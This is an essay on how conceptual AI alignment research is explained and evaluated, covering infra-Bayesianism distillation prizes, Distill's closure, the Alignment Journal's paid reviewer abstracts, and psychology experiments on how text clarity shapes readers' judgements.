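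In March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering* called infrabayesianism very promising but said it had a communication problem. Several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing explanations. He had carefully worked through three of the posts and still couldn't confidently use the ideas in his own alignment research. The job, which might include helping with a textbook, called for a good editor with sound judgement about mathematical exposition who could fully understand a theory that draws on topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advert on to category theorists and remarked that only a small number of people could follow some of the field's most advanced frameworks.

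A commenter with a background in mathematics had also given up on infra-Bayesianism, and couldn't tell whether it was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. A reader in this position waits for somebody else's opinion rather than rejecting the theory. In another discussion, a reader asked one of the field's founders whether they understood infra-Bayesianism well enough to have an opinion on it.

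Commenters on the advert did some of the explaining that the job was meant for. One reader guessed that the theory was a way to "update on your updates". Somebody replied with a short account of sets of distributions and credited the theory with finding a good way to update them. The theory's developers then corrected this account. They said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, and that the main novelty was combining this kind of uncertainty with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. They also thought that good learning algorithms might matter more in practice than a neat rule for updating. Outsiders could learn which part of the theory was new from a few paragraphs of explanation and a correction, and knowing this helps them judge whether it matters.

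According to a later reply, someone got the job and produced explanations. adamShimi (2021) had already gone through the theory in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, more than a year before Wentworth's call. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* uses pictures and high-school mathematics to motivate part of the theory. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) contains problems for people who want to learn to develop their own proofs.

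The theory kept changing, so some explanations went out of date. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which began the original series, now carries a note from its authors, who don't recommend the series to newcomers, partly because its notation is obsolete. A newer series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, first covers ordinary reinforcement learning and then generalises it. Its opening post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, is about why anyone would want such a theory.

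More explanation didn't always help the readers who most needed it. In 2023 another distiller produced a 28-page version for people who already knew some topology and measure theory. One reader who didn't know enough of either was tempted to think the agent keeps a set of distributions, drops any that prove impossible, and plans for the worst of those left. The reader suspected this was wrong but didn't know why. The urn example shows what this rule is missing, because an agent that followed it would switch its guess to red.

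### A prize for answering a question

*$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023) asked for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. The organiser suspected that the theory amounted to a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent chooses a policy π, the adversary chooses an environment *e* from the set *B* that the hypothesis allows, and the agent looks for

max over π of (min over *e* in *B* of the expected payoff from π in *e*).

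Infra-Bayesianism requires the set *B* to be convex, meaning that any random mixture of two environments in *B* is also in *B*. In a game this needs no justification, because the adversary can toss a coin to choose between two environments. If the comparison with a game held throughout, much of the difficult mathematics would rederive known results. Entrants could also win money by explaining where the comparison failed, so the prize was partly for finding out what the theory added.

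The organiser counted a three-paragraph sketch in the announcement as an entry, and would pay nobody if no other entry improved on it. The Berkeley contest had no such baseline. Four contributions brought the prize money to $1,480. One contributor was paying for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism but still relied on someone else's judgement of it. The contributor then heard from someone who had looked at it closely that it might not be very insightful, and began to expect that it would boil down to game theory.

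No entry did exactly what the organiser had asked. David Matolcsi received 75% of the prize money, or $1,110, for an explanation without mathematics. The organiser thought it was the best conceptual account so far, and gained "a decent intuitive idea" of what the theory does and doesn't do. Because the explanation didn't connect the concepts to the mathematics, it couldn't show whether the theorems went beyond game theory.

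It did lead to a more informed discussion. Readers asked whether a series of bets could trick an infra-Bayesian agent into a certain loss, and whether such a cautious agent would do worse than an ordinary Bayesian when nobody was trying to harm it. Matolcsi thought an agent with enough computing power would avoid the trap, but agreed that the theory was unnecessarily paranoid. He doubted the theory would be practical to compute, and suspected that its hypotheses would still need an unfeasible amount of detail to work well, which would undermine the main reason for preferring it. He guessed that only the basic idea of updating on evidence would help people understand how an AI system thinks. Kosoy was more hopeful that real systems would resemble infra-Bayesian agents closely enough for the theory to be useful.

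Matolcsi's distillation is the best evidence that a prize helped people judge conceptual work. His readers could at least raise objections that bore on the theory's value, and he had a reasoned opinion when he answered them. But he had learned the theory well enough to explain it, so his opinion shows what distilling did for him rather than for his readers. Nobody compared his readers' judgements with those of people who hadn't read him.

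### Why many distillations disappointed

A later commenter on *Call For Distillers* wrote that a wave of distillation projects had produced some great work but many disappointments, and that they had begun to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. The commenter said that good distillations take a lot of skill and that many people had written theirs to learn a subject. They also pointed out that contests mostly produced distillations, although Wentworth had called for distillers. Another person who had written several distillations thought that most of those on the forum, including many of their own, had helped the writer but almost no one else.

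One critic of the contest argued that hardly anybody knows how to reliably write good explanations, so money and encouragement would mainly produce mediocre ones. The critic's follow-up, *Exposition as science*, collects ideas for studying what makes explanations work. Wentworth broadly agreed and conceded that his call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. But he thought great explainers should be unusually easy for funders to identify, because even people with little expertise can read their work and see whether it makes sense. He thought the main danger was that readers would wrongly believe they had understood, which they could guard against by trying to use what they had learned.

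One commenter suggested paying for distillations according to the upvotes they received, with larger sums at 10, 25 and 50 points. Another noted elsewhere that a writer who explains well but doesn't understand the subject will produce something popular and misleading, and a prize based on upvotes would reward that work.

Commenters also disagreed about what the job was. Two thought the word "distillation" was misleading, because readers often need an idea expanded. One said they could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but this left readers with leaps too large to make. The other contrasted a dense proof with a long explanation full of examples and diagrams, and thought only the proof sounded distilled. A contest that rewards concision may therefore encourage writers to leave out the steps outsiders need to judge an argument.

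Another objection was that distillation isn't really separate from original research. Researchers also start out confused and work towards understanding, and somebody writing an explanation may discover that the original is wrong. One commenter thought the separation made more sense in mathematics, where a theorem still holds if it is badly written. In conceptual alignment work, people argue across posts, papers and talks, and an explanation is one more contribution to the argument. The review of natural abstractions supports this view, because explaining the theory required supplying proofs and challenging claims. If good distillation requires this much, students new to the field will rarely manage it in a few weeks.

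Distillers may not get much credit either. One commenter told an academic forum about a plan to rewrite a handbook chapter on ageing in livelier language, with full credit to its author. Several people called the plan plagiarism. Another commenter replied that most academics would be pleased, as long as the post began with a link and a sentence of acknowledgement.

### What would count as evidence?

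A distillation prize or job improves judgement if readers of the resulting explanation get better at telling good work from bad. Comparing them with readers of the original would show this only if the texts included both sound and flawed arguments. For example, if readers of the originals accepted 60% of the sound arguments and 50% of the flawed ones, while readers of the distillations accepted 80% and 70%, the distillations would have made people more trusting but no better at telling the two apart.

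Readers should also have to use the idea on a problem that the text doesn't solve. The urn would work well for infra-Bayesianism, because somebody who knows only the slogan about planning for the worst will probably guess red. No problem like this can show whether a theory is important, but researchers could still ask readers what would make it unimportant, and see whether they raise specific doubts like Matolcsi's or just repeat what they have heard about its reputation.

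A commenter on Wentworth's call suggested a quicker check: sitting next to someone from the intended audience while they read a draft and think aloud. Testing each of the 19 leading entries this way on three new readers, at an hour per reader, would have taken the Berkeley organiser 57 hours, less than half the time people spent running the contest.

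## What can a journal add through explanation and published review?

A journal can give people who explain ideas well a publication that counts towards an academic career. It can also get experts to read a paper closely and publish what they found, so other readers don't have to assess it from scratch. Distill, where Olah and Carter described research debt, aimed mainly to give explainers that credit. The Alignment Journal, which opened to submissions in October 2026, puts more effort into publishing what reviewers learn.

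### Why Distill stopped

In March 2017 Olah, blogging as colah (2017), announced that he would co-edit Distill instead of writing deep learning articles for his own site, which people had read more than two million times. He described Distill as a visual, interactive journal that emphasised human understanding. It published pieces that ordinary journals had little room for, such as Gabriel Goh's interactive explanation of momentum, a technique that speeds up the training of AI systems. It also hosted a debate among researchers about a controversial paper and had a prize for clarity in machine learning.

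On 2 July 2021 the editors of Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They had founded the journal on the theory that researchers wrote too few good explanations because institutions didn't count them as real publications. After four years they no longer believed this, because they had found that open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared and conservative ones weren't impressed by Distill. They thought the main obstacle was the work each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. Olah, who had earlier blamed the shortage of distillers partly on the lack of a career, helped draft the statement and now doubted that a journal could do much about the shortage.

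The editors did much of the work. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping authors with diagrams, writing style and structure. If 50 hours of editing saves each reader half an hour, a hundred readers together save as much time as the editing took, so this was probably a good use of time overall. But the editors were volunteers who did it on top of their jobs, and several burned out.

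Distill's editors also found it hard to help authors and judge them at the same time. An editor might spend weeks championing an article and then have to reject it. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors, but a co-author can't be an independent judge. Critics also complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, and the editors held back several of their own that they thought readers would value. An adjunct distiller who works closely with one researcher faces a similar conflict.

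The editors concluded that most authors should publish their articles themselves. They doubted that ordinary peer review was very good at catching errors, but had noticed that reviewers worked far harder when a paper seemed important and others would treat their comments as a scientific contribution.

### From a conference to a journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of conferences on the theory of alignment. After the first, in 2024, the organisers reviewed and published nine papers. In Proceedings of ILIAD (2025), they report that this took more than eight months, which they considered far too long. They had also randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, they offered to pay reviewers and asked some to write a public account of the paper they had reviewed.

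MacKinlay and Riedel announced a permanent journal in early 2026 (*An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*). It would focus on conceptual and theoretical research that needs more careful assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to do well at a machine learning conference. They expected the first submissions in April at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

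By September the journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers. On 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced that anyone could submit. The journal's home page then listed a paper under review, about who should approve the actions of AI agents that may not be fully aligned. The journal doesn't appear to have published anything by that date, so the evidence about how its methods work still comes from ODYSSEY.

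### What the journal accepts

In September the Alignment Journal published three criteria for accepting papers:

- Correctness means that the claims are worth believing. Proofs and arguments have to be sound, and authors have to display serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract.
- Insight means that the paper improves people's understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score isn't enough.
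- Value means that the paper is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It isn't enough that somebody might find it useful one day.

A paper is correct if the support for its claim holds, and valuable if the work matters. To be evaluable, it must also let readers identify the claim, which the journal addresses in its description of what it publishes. A submission should make a claim that would still be important without its particular models, datasets and benchmarks. The journal accepts, for example, "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong".

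This is a demanding standard for some of the best-known conceptual work. The argument from evolution and birth control could meet it if its conclusion were that AI systems trained in a certain way will acquire stray goals. The weaker claim that they might acquire such goals would be much harder to disprove. Shard theory, as Chan summarised it in 2022, would have had trouble meeting the standard because nobody had explained how to tell whether a network contains a shard.

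Distillers could publish in the journal, because it doesn't require strict novelty and accepts synthesis work that meets all three criteria. The review of natural abstractions, which supplies missing proofs and lists nine claims, seems like the kind of paper the editors want. They also want negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Soares's unfinished attempt to restate Wentworth's mathematics probably wouldn't qualify, since he couldn't tell whether the theory or the explanation was at fault.

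The editors reject some submissions without sending them to reviewers. Common cases include:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- tests of what AI systems can do, or tend to do, that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- descriptions of what somebody found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- essays that set out a research agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
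- surveys without deep synthesis.

Clarity isn't one of the journal's three criteria. Distill's editors would spend days making an article easier to follow, but this journal mostly leaves that work to the author. Its staff plan to help with formatting, and reviewers can comment on the writing, but a correct and valuable paper could still be very hard to read.

A commenter on the first announcement thought that most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, and wanted the journal to consider speculative philosophy that isn't clear "even in the author's mind" but might make progress on something important. They admitted that reviewers would find such work especially hard to judge.

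Riedel, a physicist and one of the two managing editors, was sympathetic but cautious. He thought the journal could review philosophy well only if it had a good editor for it, and that even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. He had considered separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections, but thought they would be hard to get right so early. He also wrote that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded "the sort of work that actually matters", and asked for a list of philosophy papers it should publish. The scope announced in September includes moral philosophy and decision theory but still requires precision, so the commenter's unfinished investigations would probably have to stay on forums and blogs. The criteria may also affect what researchers choose to work on.

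Another commenter thought the announcement seemed to address LessWrong readers rather than academics in general, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". The editors replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language. It is a small point, but the journal hopes to make alignment research legible to funders and researchers in neighbouring fields, and its editors hadn't noticed that they were using their own community's jargon.

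### How a reviewer abstract is written

Most journals disclose only that a paper passed review. Public reviews reveal much more, but people may be less honest in them, and readers have to work through a long conversation in which some objections turn out to be mistaken. The Alignment Journal's alternative is a short public account of an accepted paper, written by one of its reviewers. The journal first called this a reviewer abstract and now calls it a review summary.

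The process planned in early 2026 has five steps:

1. An editor recruits reviewers, who discuss the paper privately with its author. The author doesn't know who they are.
2. If the journal accepts the paper, the editor asks one reviewer to write the abstract. This reviewer can reuse anything from the discussion, including the words of the author and the other reviewers.
3. The reviewer summarises the paper, explains its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and identifies who might want to read it. The ODYSSEY instructions suggested 150 to 500 words.
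4. The author and the editor can ask for changes. The author doesn't have to endorse the result, but if they can't reach an agreement, the author can withdraw the paper and the journal publishes nothing.
5. The journal publishes the reviewer's abstract next to the author's. Any of the reviewers can sign it.

The ODYSSEY organisers told reviewers to avoid any overall verdict. If part of a paper was weak, they should "describe the deficiencies explicitly" instead of calling it weak. A reader could then form an opinion without having to trust the reviewer's reputation. Reviewers who loved or hated a paper were free to say so on social media.

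This rule works best for readers who know how much each deficiency matters. Carlsmith suspected that he and the superforecasters mainly weighed the same considerations differently, and a reviewer who gives no verdict doesn't show how much weight they give each one. An outsider who reads that a theorem assumes that copies of an agent can recognise one another may not know whether this is a routine simplification or a fatal problem. The reviewer probably knows, but the instructions discourage them from simply saying so.

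Some people suggested that editors should write these abstracts instead. The managing editors agreed that an editor might be more neutral, because reviewers may repeat their first report rather than revise it thoroughly, which is more work and makes it obvious that they have changed their minds. But the managing editors planned to pay reviewers and not editors, so they didn't want to give editors more work. They also preferred to choose the writer at the end of the process, when it would be clearer which reviewer was best suited.

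Reviewers can also use the abstract to admit the limits of their expertise. The ILIAD organisers would accept an imperfect review of an unusual paper if the alternative was no review, and they pointed out that the reviewer could then tell readers how uncertain the judgement was. This would be useful for a theory such as infra-Bayesianism, which few people understand well enough to judge. Readers can't tell from an ordinary acceptance how confident the reviewers were or whether they finished checking the proofs.

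### Two abstracts of one paper

Abram Demski, who had advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, submitted the paper *Communication & Trust* to ODYSSEY. It concerns updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent sticks to the plan that looked best before it learned anything. The infra-Bayesian agent in the urn example does something similar. An agent that reconsiders after every observation may foresee that it will abandon a plan it now prefers, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. Demski wanted to show that an agent using UDT would have no such reason.

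The Alignment Journal reproduces his abstract, which has about 100 words, and one of about 500 words by his reviewer, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann.

| Question | Demski's abstract | Herrmann's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| What is new? | Another attempt to prove that UDT would choose itself, using communication between an agent's successive moments | A definition of a fair decision problem, and two theorems about when UDT avoids rewriting itself |
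| What do the theorems show? | Not stated | In certain fair problems, UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it trusts itself to follow its own advice. Under some conditions, this trust is justified |
| How strong are the assumptions? | Earlier proofs relied on strong ones | These proofs do too |
| Can the framework compare UDT with its rivals? | Not stated | Only to a limited extent, because Demski designed it for UDT |
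| Is the mathematics surprising? | Not stated | No. The main contribution is to make concepts clearer |

A non-specialist would get little from Demski's abstract, which assumes some knowledge of agent boundaries, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, and mentions six earlier works in six sentences. It could also mislead readers about the assumptions behind his results. Demski writes that earlier proofs were "not entirely satisfying" because they relied on strong assumptions, and then introduces his own attempt, so many readers would conclude that his avoids them. Herrmann warns that the new theorems also need strong assumptions, and that readers should examine them carefully.

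Herrmann also explains what makes a decision problem fair, which he thinks may be the more important contribution. If a game show fined everyone who uses UDT, whatever they chose, they would do badly, but this wouldn't show anything wrong with their decisions. If decision theorists could agree on which problems are fair, they could compare theories better. But Demski's framework isn't yet impartial, because it treats two copies of an agent that see different colours in the same way as one agent that might have seen either colour. This favours UDT, which looks for the best plan across all possible observations, over theories that choose after observing.

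Someone deciding whether to fund this research could learn from Herrmann that the result is conditional, that it doesn't show UDT is better than its rivals, and that its definition of fairness might be useful to people who reject UDT. They still couldn't check the proofs or tell whether the assumptions are reasonable. Neither abstract mentions AI, so they also wouldn't learn why an agent's trust in itself matters for alignment. Herrmann was writing for potential readers of the paper, who would probably know this already.

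The comparison isn't entirely fair to Demski, because Herrmann had five times as many words. Some of the most useful caveats came from Demski, who acknowledged in the paper that his framework fits UDT best. Herrmann put them where readers would see them before deciding whether to read on. The journal's correctness criterion could have much the same effect by requiring authors to put serious caveats in their abstracts. An independent reviewer seems more necessary for judgements that authors rarely volunteer, such as Herrmann's warning that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic.

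The other two published examples contain similar corrections. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson studied when wide neural networks with random settings behave like random functions. Their anonymous reviewer called the result a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known work, which isn't clear from the abstract. In Aryeh Brill's mathematical model, general abilities appear abruptly once an AI system is large enough. His reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained that the model calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity between general and specialised abilities. Nothing in it learns, so the sudden change comes from comparing systems of different sizes and doesn't happen during training. Saurous added that the paper doesn't explain why the change is so sudden, and that it is unclear how far to believe the model.

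All three reviewers gave reasons for their criticisms, but they didn't entirely avoid verdicts. Herrmann ended by recommending that people interested in UDT or in comparing decision theories read the paper carefully. The editors chose these reviews to advertise the idea, so they are probably among the better ones.

### What it costs

The ODYSSEY organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to whoever wrote the abstract. They estimated the cost at about $850 a paper, assuming an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus the abstract. When they published these figures, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

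The journal's proposed rates were higher. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline. Writing the abstract would earn another $300. For a 20-page paper, this works out as follows:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, plus the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
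| Doubling for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

A paper with two standard reviewers and an excellent third who also wrote the abstract would cost $2,700. The editors thought an average of about $3,000 was reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

The abstract itself accounts for only about a ninth of the $2,700, and about an eighth of the cost at ODYSSEY. It is cheap because the reviewer has already done the reading. An independent distiller has to spend hours understanding a difficult paper before writing anything. A reviewer normally spends those hours too, but readers don't benefit from them directly. The reviewer abstract therefore takes much less extra work than the 50 hours of help that Distill's editors gave some articles, though it doesn't change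 the article.

The editors expected problems with paying people. Money might replace the goodwill that makes researchers review papers for free, and reviewers might argue about whether their work was excellent. Government employees and some foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal planned to let reviewers donate the money to charity. Paying by the page could make editors favour short papers, but the managing editors didn't mind this much, because long papers take longer to review. At ODYSSEY the first reports had arrived promptly but later replies were slow, so the editors were considering rewarding speed throughout the discussion.

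They didn't mention that the bonus for writing the abstract may also encourage reviewers to recommend acceptance. Only accepted papers get an abstract, so a reviewer who recommends rejection gives up the chance of $300. With three reviewers, each has on average a one-in-three chance of being asked to write it, so the incentive is worth about $100. This is small compared with the rest of the fee, but the journal could remove the incentive by paying someone to write a similar account of each rejected paper.

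Burnout among editors may be a more serious risk. Distill lost volunteer editors to it, and the Alignment Journal planned to pay its reviewers but not its editors. The journal has staff to run its operations and software, and its editors aren't supposed to rewrite papers, but they have to find suitable reviewers, moderate discussions, judge the quality of reviews and settle arguments about wording. They may also get many poor submissions written by AI. Readers suggested filtering these, or requiring a deposit that authors would lose if their paper was junk. Riedel expected that editors could reject such papers by hand at first, and noted that Quantum, a ten-year-old physics journal, hadn't been overwhelmed even though it readily waives its fees.

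### Do authors get too much say?

An author who dislikes a reviewer's abstract can threaten to withdraw the paper. By then several people have spent weeks on it, and the managing editors wrote that a withdrawal would be "very unfortunate". They planned to have the editor work hard to find wording that both sides could accept, which could easily mean toning down a criticism. But an author who withdraws loses a publication, so reviewers have some bargaining power too.

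The organisers had worried about arguments over the ODYSSEY abstracts, but there were very few. Reviewers may have written accurate criticism that authors accepted, or they may have left out anything likely to cause trouble. They may be particularly tempted to leave things out at the journal, which plans to reveal reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper. In a small field, the author may later review the reviewer's own work. Reviewers can sign anonymously, and in unusual cases editors can keep a reviewer's identity secret permanently.

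The published examples don't look timid. Herrmann and Saurous both signed theirs and described serious limitations. But we can't tell from these examples what the reviewers left out. The editors could find out by comparing each abstract with the reviewer's first confidential report and counting the objections that were dropped without the author having answered them. They have promised to publish aggregated data about how the journal works, and it would be useful to include this count.

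### What happens to rejected papers?

A rejected paper gets no reviewer abstract. Its author can publish the review discussion, and a reviewer can post their own comments elsewhere, but neither has to. Authors who think a review was unfair have the strongest motive to publish it, while those whose argument had a clear and fatal flaw have little reason to.

The journal also lists papers under review. If one disappears from the list without being published, readers can infer that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it, but they can't tell whether it contained an error, fell short on importance, or led to a disagreement about the abstract. The editors recognised that the public list might discourage some authors, but most of the feedback they had received supported it.

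Outsiders often need an explanation of bad work more than of good work. When Open Philanthropy published its reviews of MIRI's early papers, people could see why its advisers were sceptical. The Alignment Journal might have rejected the same papers as not valuable enough, and nobody outside the process would have learned why. Other researchers can still submit refutations to the journal, but someone has to write them, and they have to be interesting enough to publish as papers.

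### Arguments that don't stop at publication

Much conceptual work develops through long exchanges on forums. In the discussion of shard theory, for example, Turner's position became much clearer when he gave separate probabilities for two claims about reward. A journal can publish the conclusion of such an exchange as a paper, but a single paper with one reviewer's abstract is an awkward way to represent the views of several people who are still changing their minds.

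The ILIAD organisers wanted to keep some of the advantages of forums. A forum post gets comments within hours, often from the people most interested in it, whereas a journal ensures that someone carefully reads a manuscript others might ignore. The organisers therefore suggested letting people volunteer to review a particular paper, and the Alignment Journal has adopted this. Editors still decide whether a volunteer is suitable. The review is meant to resemble a private forum discussion, with only the abstract made public at the end.

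Privacy may make the reviewers' discussion more honest, but readers can't check whether the abstract represents that discussion fairly. If two reviewers disagreed about whether an assumption was reasonable, readers will find out only if the reviewer who wrote the abstract mentions it. The other reviewers can decline to sign, but readers can't infer much from a missing signature, since a reviewer might prefer to remain anonymous.

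In 2025 the organisers were also considering letting authors keep updating their papers, and reviewing a paper again if someone found a problem or it turned out to be unusually important. The policy announced in September 2026 treats the published article as a permanent and unchanging record. This makes the article easier to cite, but it suits some conceptual work badly. Harwood and Gillen trusted every step of Wentworth and Lorell's proof until a numerical search revealed the flaw. A conscientious reviewer could easily have read the proof just as carefully, written a clear and favourable abstract, and never run the search.

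A reader of the 2025 plans asked for published papers to link to public discussions, where an objection like this might appear. The organisers were willing to let authors add such links, but didn't want to decide which discussions deserved readers' time. An author whose proof had failed would then have to choose whether to link to the evidence.

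## How does the clarity of a text change what readers think of it?

People who run distillation prizes, write synthesis posts or publish reviewer abstracts hope that a clearer text will help readers judge the work behind it. Psychologists have tested the simpler question of whether readers think better or worse of the same content when it is easier or harder to follow. The answer depends on the readers and on what makes the text hard. None of the experiments used texts about AI alignment, so the results apply to it only as far as its readers and arguments resemble those in the experiments.

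### Admiring what one can't follow

The anthropologist Dan Sperber lived in Paris in the days of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida, and noticed that readers too often thought a passage was profound because they couldn't understand it. He calls this the guru effect, and explains it in *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009) as a sensible habit that can go wrong.

People expect what they hear or read to be worth the effort of understanding it. When someone with no particular authority is confusing, they lower their expectations and may stop trying. When they trust the speaker, they expect to gain more by making more effort. In Sperber's example, Lucy's teacher tells her that cucumbers are 95% water. Lucy thinks of water as something that flows, so she can't see how this could be true, but she trusts her teacher and decides that the puzzle is worth thinking about. She is right to do so, but the same reasoning would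 keep her puzzling over a meaningless statement.

An adult who reads an obscure passage can suppose that the author had no good reason to be obscure, or that the thought was too deep to put simply. Readers who already admire the author almost automatically assume the thought was deep. Sperber sees no great harm in this until they treat the supposed depth as further evidence of the author's merit, because their admiration then reinforces itself. In the English version, *The Guru Effect*, he argues that this reinforcement can get out of control when a whole population reads this way.

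Arguments should be safer than assertions, but only for readers who can follow them. Those readers would find a proof just as convincing if a known crook presented it. Sperber imagines a pupil, Bob, who didn't understand his teacher's proof that there is no largest prime number, but believes the conclusion because the teacher has proved it. Someone would be doing the same if they couldn't follow the theorems of infra-Bayesianism but felt that the theorems strengthened the case for it.

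Sperber offers examples and a mechanism but no measurements, and he allows that the philosophers he quotes may have had important thoughts that they couldn't express more simply. There is some experimental support for what he says about authority. According to PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (2022), Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues found that people believed obscure nonsense more readily when it seemed to come from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. Because the nonsense was obscure in both cases, the comparison doesn't show that obscurity itself earns respect.

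*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) came closer to testing that. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who had postgraduate degrees and some experience of reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and scored the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to a randomly chosen one of the two abstracts. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, whose symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

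| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

Eriksson had predicted that the equation would impress people from the humanities and social sciences but not people with technical degrees. The equation's overall advantage is small compared with the variation between participants (a standard deviation of 21 points), but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The equation swayed the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, at least as much as it swayed those who had read 10 to 100.

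The extra sentence puzzled readers, but it also indicated that the researchers had built a mathematical model. Somebody who can't check an equation might reasonably conclude that the paper contained more work. Eriksson didn't include a version with an equation that made sense, so the experiment can't show whether readers were impressed by the mathematics or by not understanding it. He also points out that something other than mathematical training might explain why the technical group did better. He cites a similar result from another field, a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues in which non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying if they contained irrelevant neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse.

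### When difficulty counts against the author

Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted that they had used complicated language to make an academic essay seem more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that this tends to have the opposite effect.

He took extracts from six applications to study English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version he replaced only every third one. Each of 71 undergraduates read one extract, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence. On a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident acceptance, the originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully altered versions −2.1.

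Mechanically replacing short words with long ones may just produce bad prose, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse. From 25 abstracts of sociology dissertations, he picked the one with the highest proportion of long words and replaced those words with shorter ones. Among 85 students, those who read the simplified abstract rated its author's intelligence 4.80 out of 7 on average, and those who read the original rated it 4.26. The font also affected ratings. When 51 other students read an application essay, their average rating of the author's intelligence was 4.50 in an ordinary font and 4.04 in one that was hard to read.

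The evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer makes it sound. He reports the difference between the three versions of the applications as significant at the 5% level, but the statistic he gives (F = 2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 9%. The p-value for the dissertation abstract is almost exactly 5%, and the one for the font is below 5% only with a one-sided test. The experiments found effects in the same direction, which is some support for his conclusion, but a sceptic would want larger experiments.

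In one experiment that bears directly on the guru effect, Oppenheimer gave each of 39 students one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and told half of them who had written it. The students rated the author's intelligence out of 7.

| | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew it was Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Students who didn't know | 4.7 | 4.0 |

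Descartes's name raised ratings by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler translation did. If Sperber is right that admirers treat obscurity as a sign of depth, the complex translation should have lowered Descartes's ratings less than an unknown author's, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence against Sperber, because about ten students read each combination of name and translation, and they didn't find the complex translation much harder (they rated its difficulty 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the simpler one).

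Oppenheimer also found that readers may overcorrect for difficulty if they can see its cause. He printed some copies of an application essay on a machine that was running out of toner. Among the 27 students, those who read the faint, streaky copy gave the applicant an average of 2.0 on the admission scale, compared with −1.8 from those who read a clear copy. He thinks they knew that the toner was making the essay hard to read, tried not to hold it against the applicant, and overdid it. The sample is tiny, but readers of a theorist who is famous for explaining things badly might similarly blame all their trouble on the prose and give the theory too much credit.

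An unintelligible equation raised readers' opinions, whereas unnecessary long words lowered them. Oppenheimer suggests that his students may have disliked the long words because they could understand them and see that the content was simple. Many of Eriksson's readers couldn't tell that the equation was meaningless. Readers may blame the writer for a difficult text if they can work out what it says, and give the writer the benefit of the doubt if they can't. This explanation is a guess, since nobody compared the two kinds of difficulty in one experiment, and Oppenheimer mostly asked about the author's intelligence while Eriksson asked about the quality of the research.

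Oppenheimer also warned that experts might react differently from students. Experts read their field's jargon fluently, and may take its absence as a sign that the writer doesn't belong to the field. A distiller who removes the jargon could therefore win over outsiders but lose some credibility with specialists.

### Feeling able to judge

Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues study how easy texts affect readers' trust in their own judgement. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes an experiment in which 73 German adults read four real articles about medical research. They were supposed to advise a friend on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two articles came from publications for experts, and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. Participants found both kinds credible, but they agreed more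 with the claims in the popular articles, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say that they needed an expert. *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, in Times Higher Education, includes the researchers' suggestion that a simplified account may make readers feel they already have a fairly complete picture.

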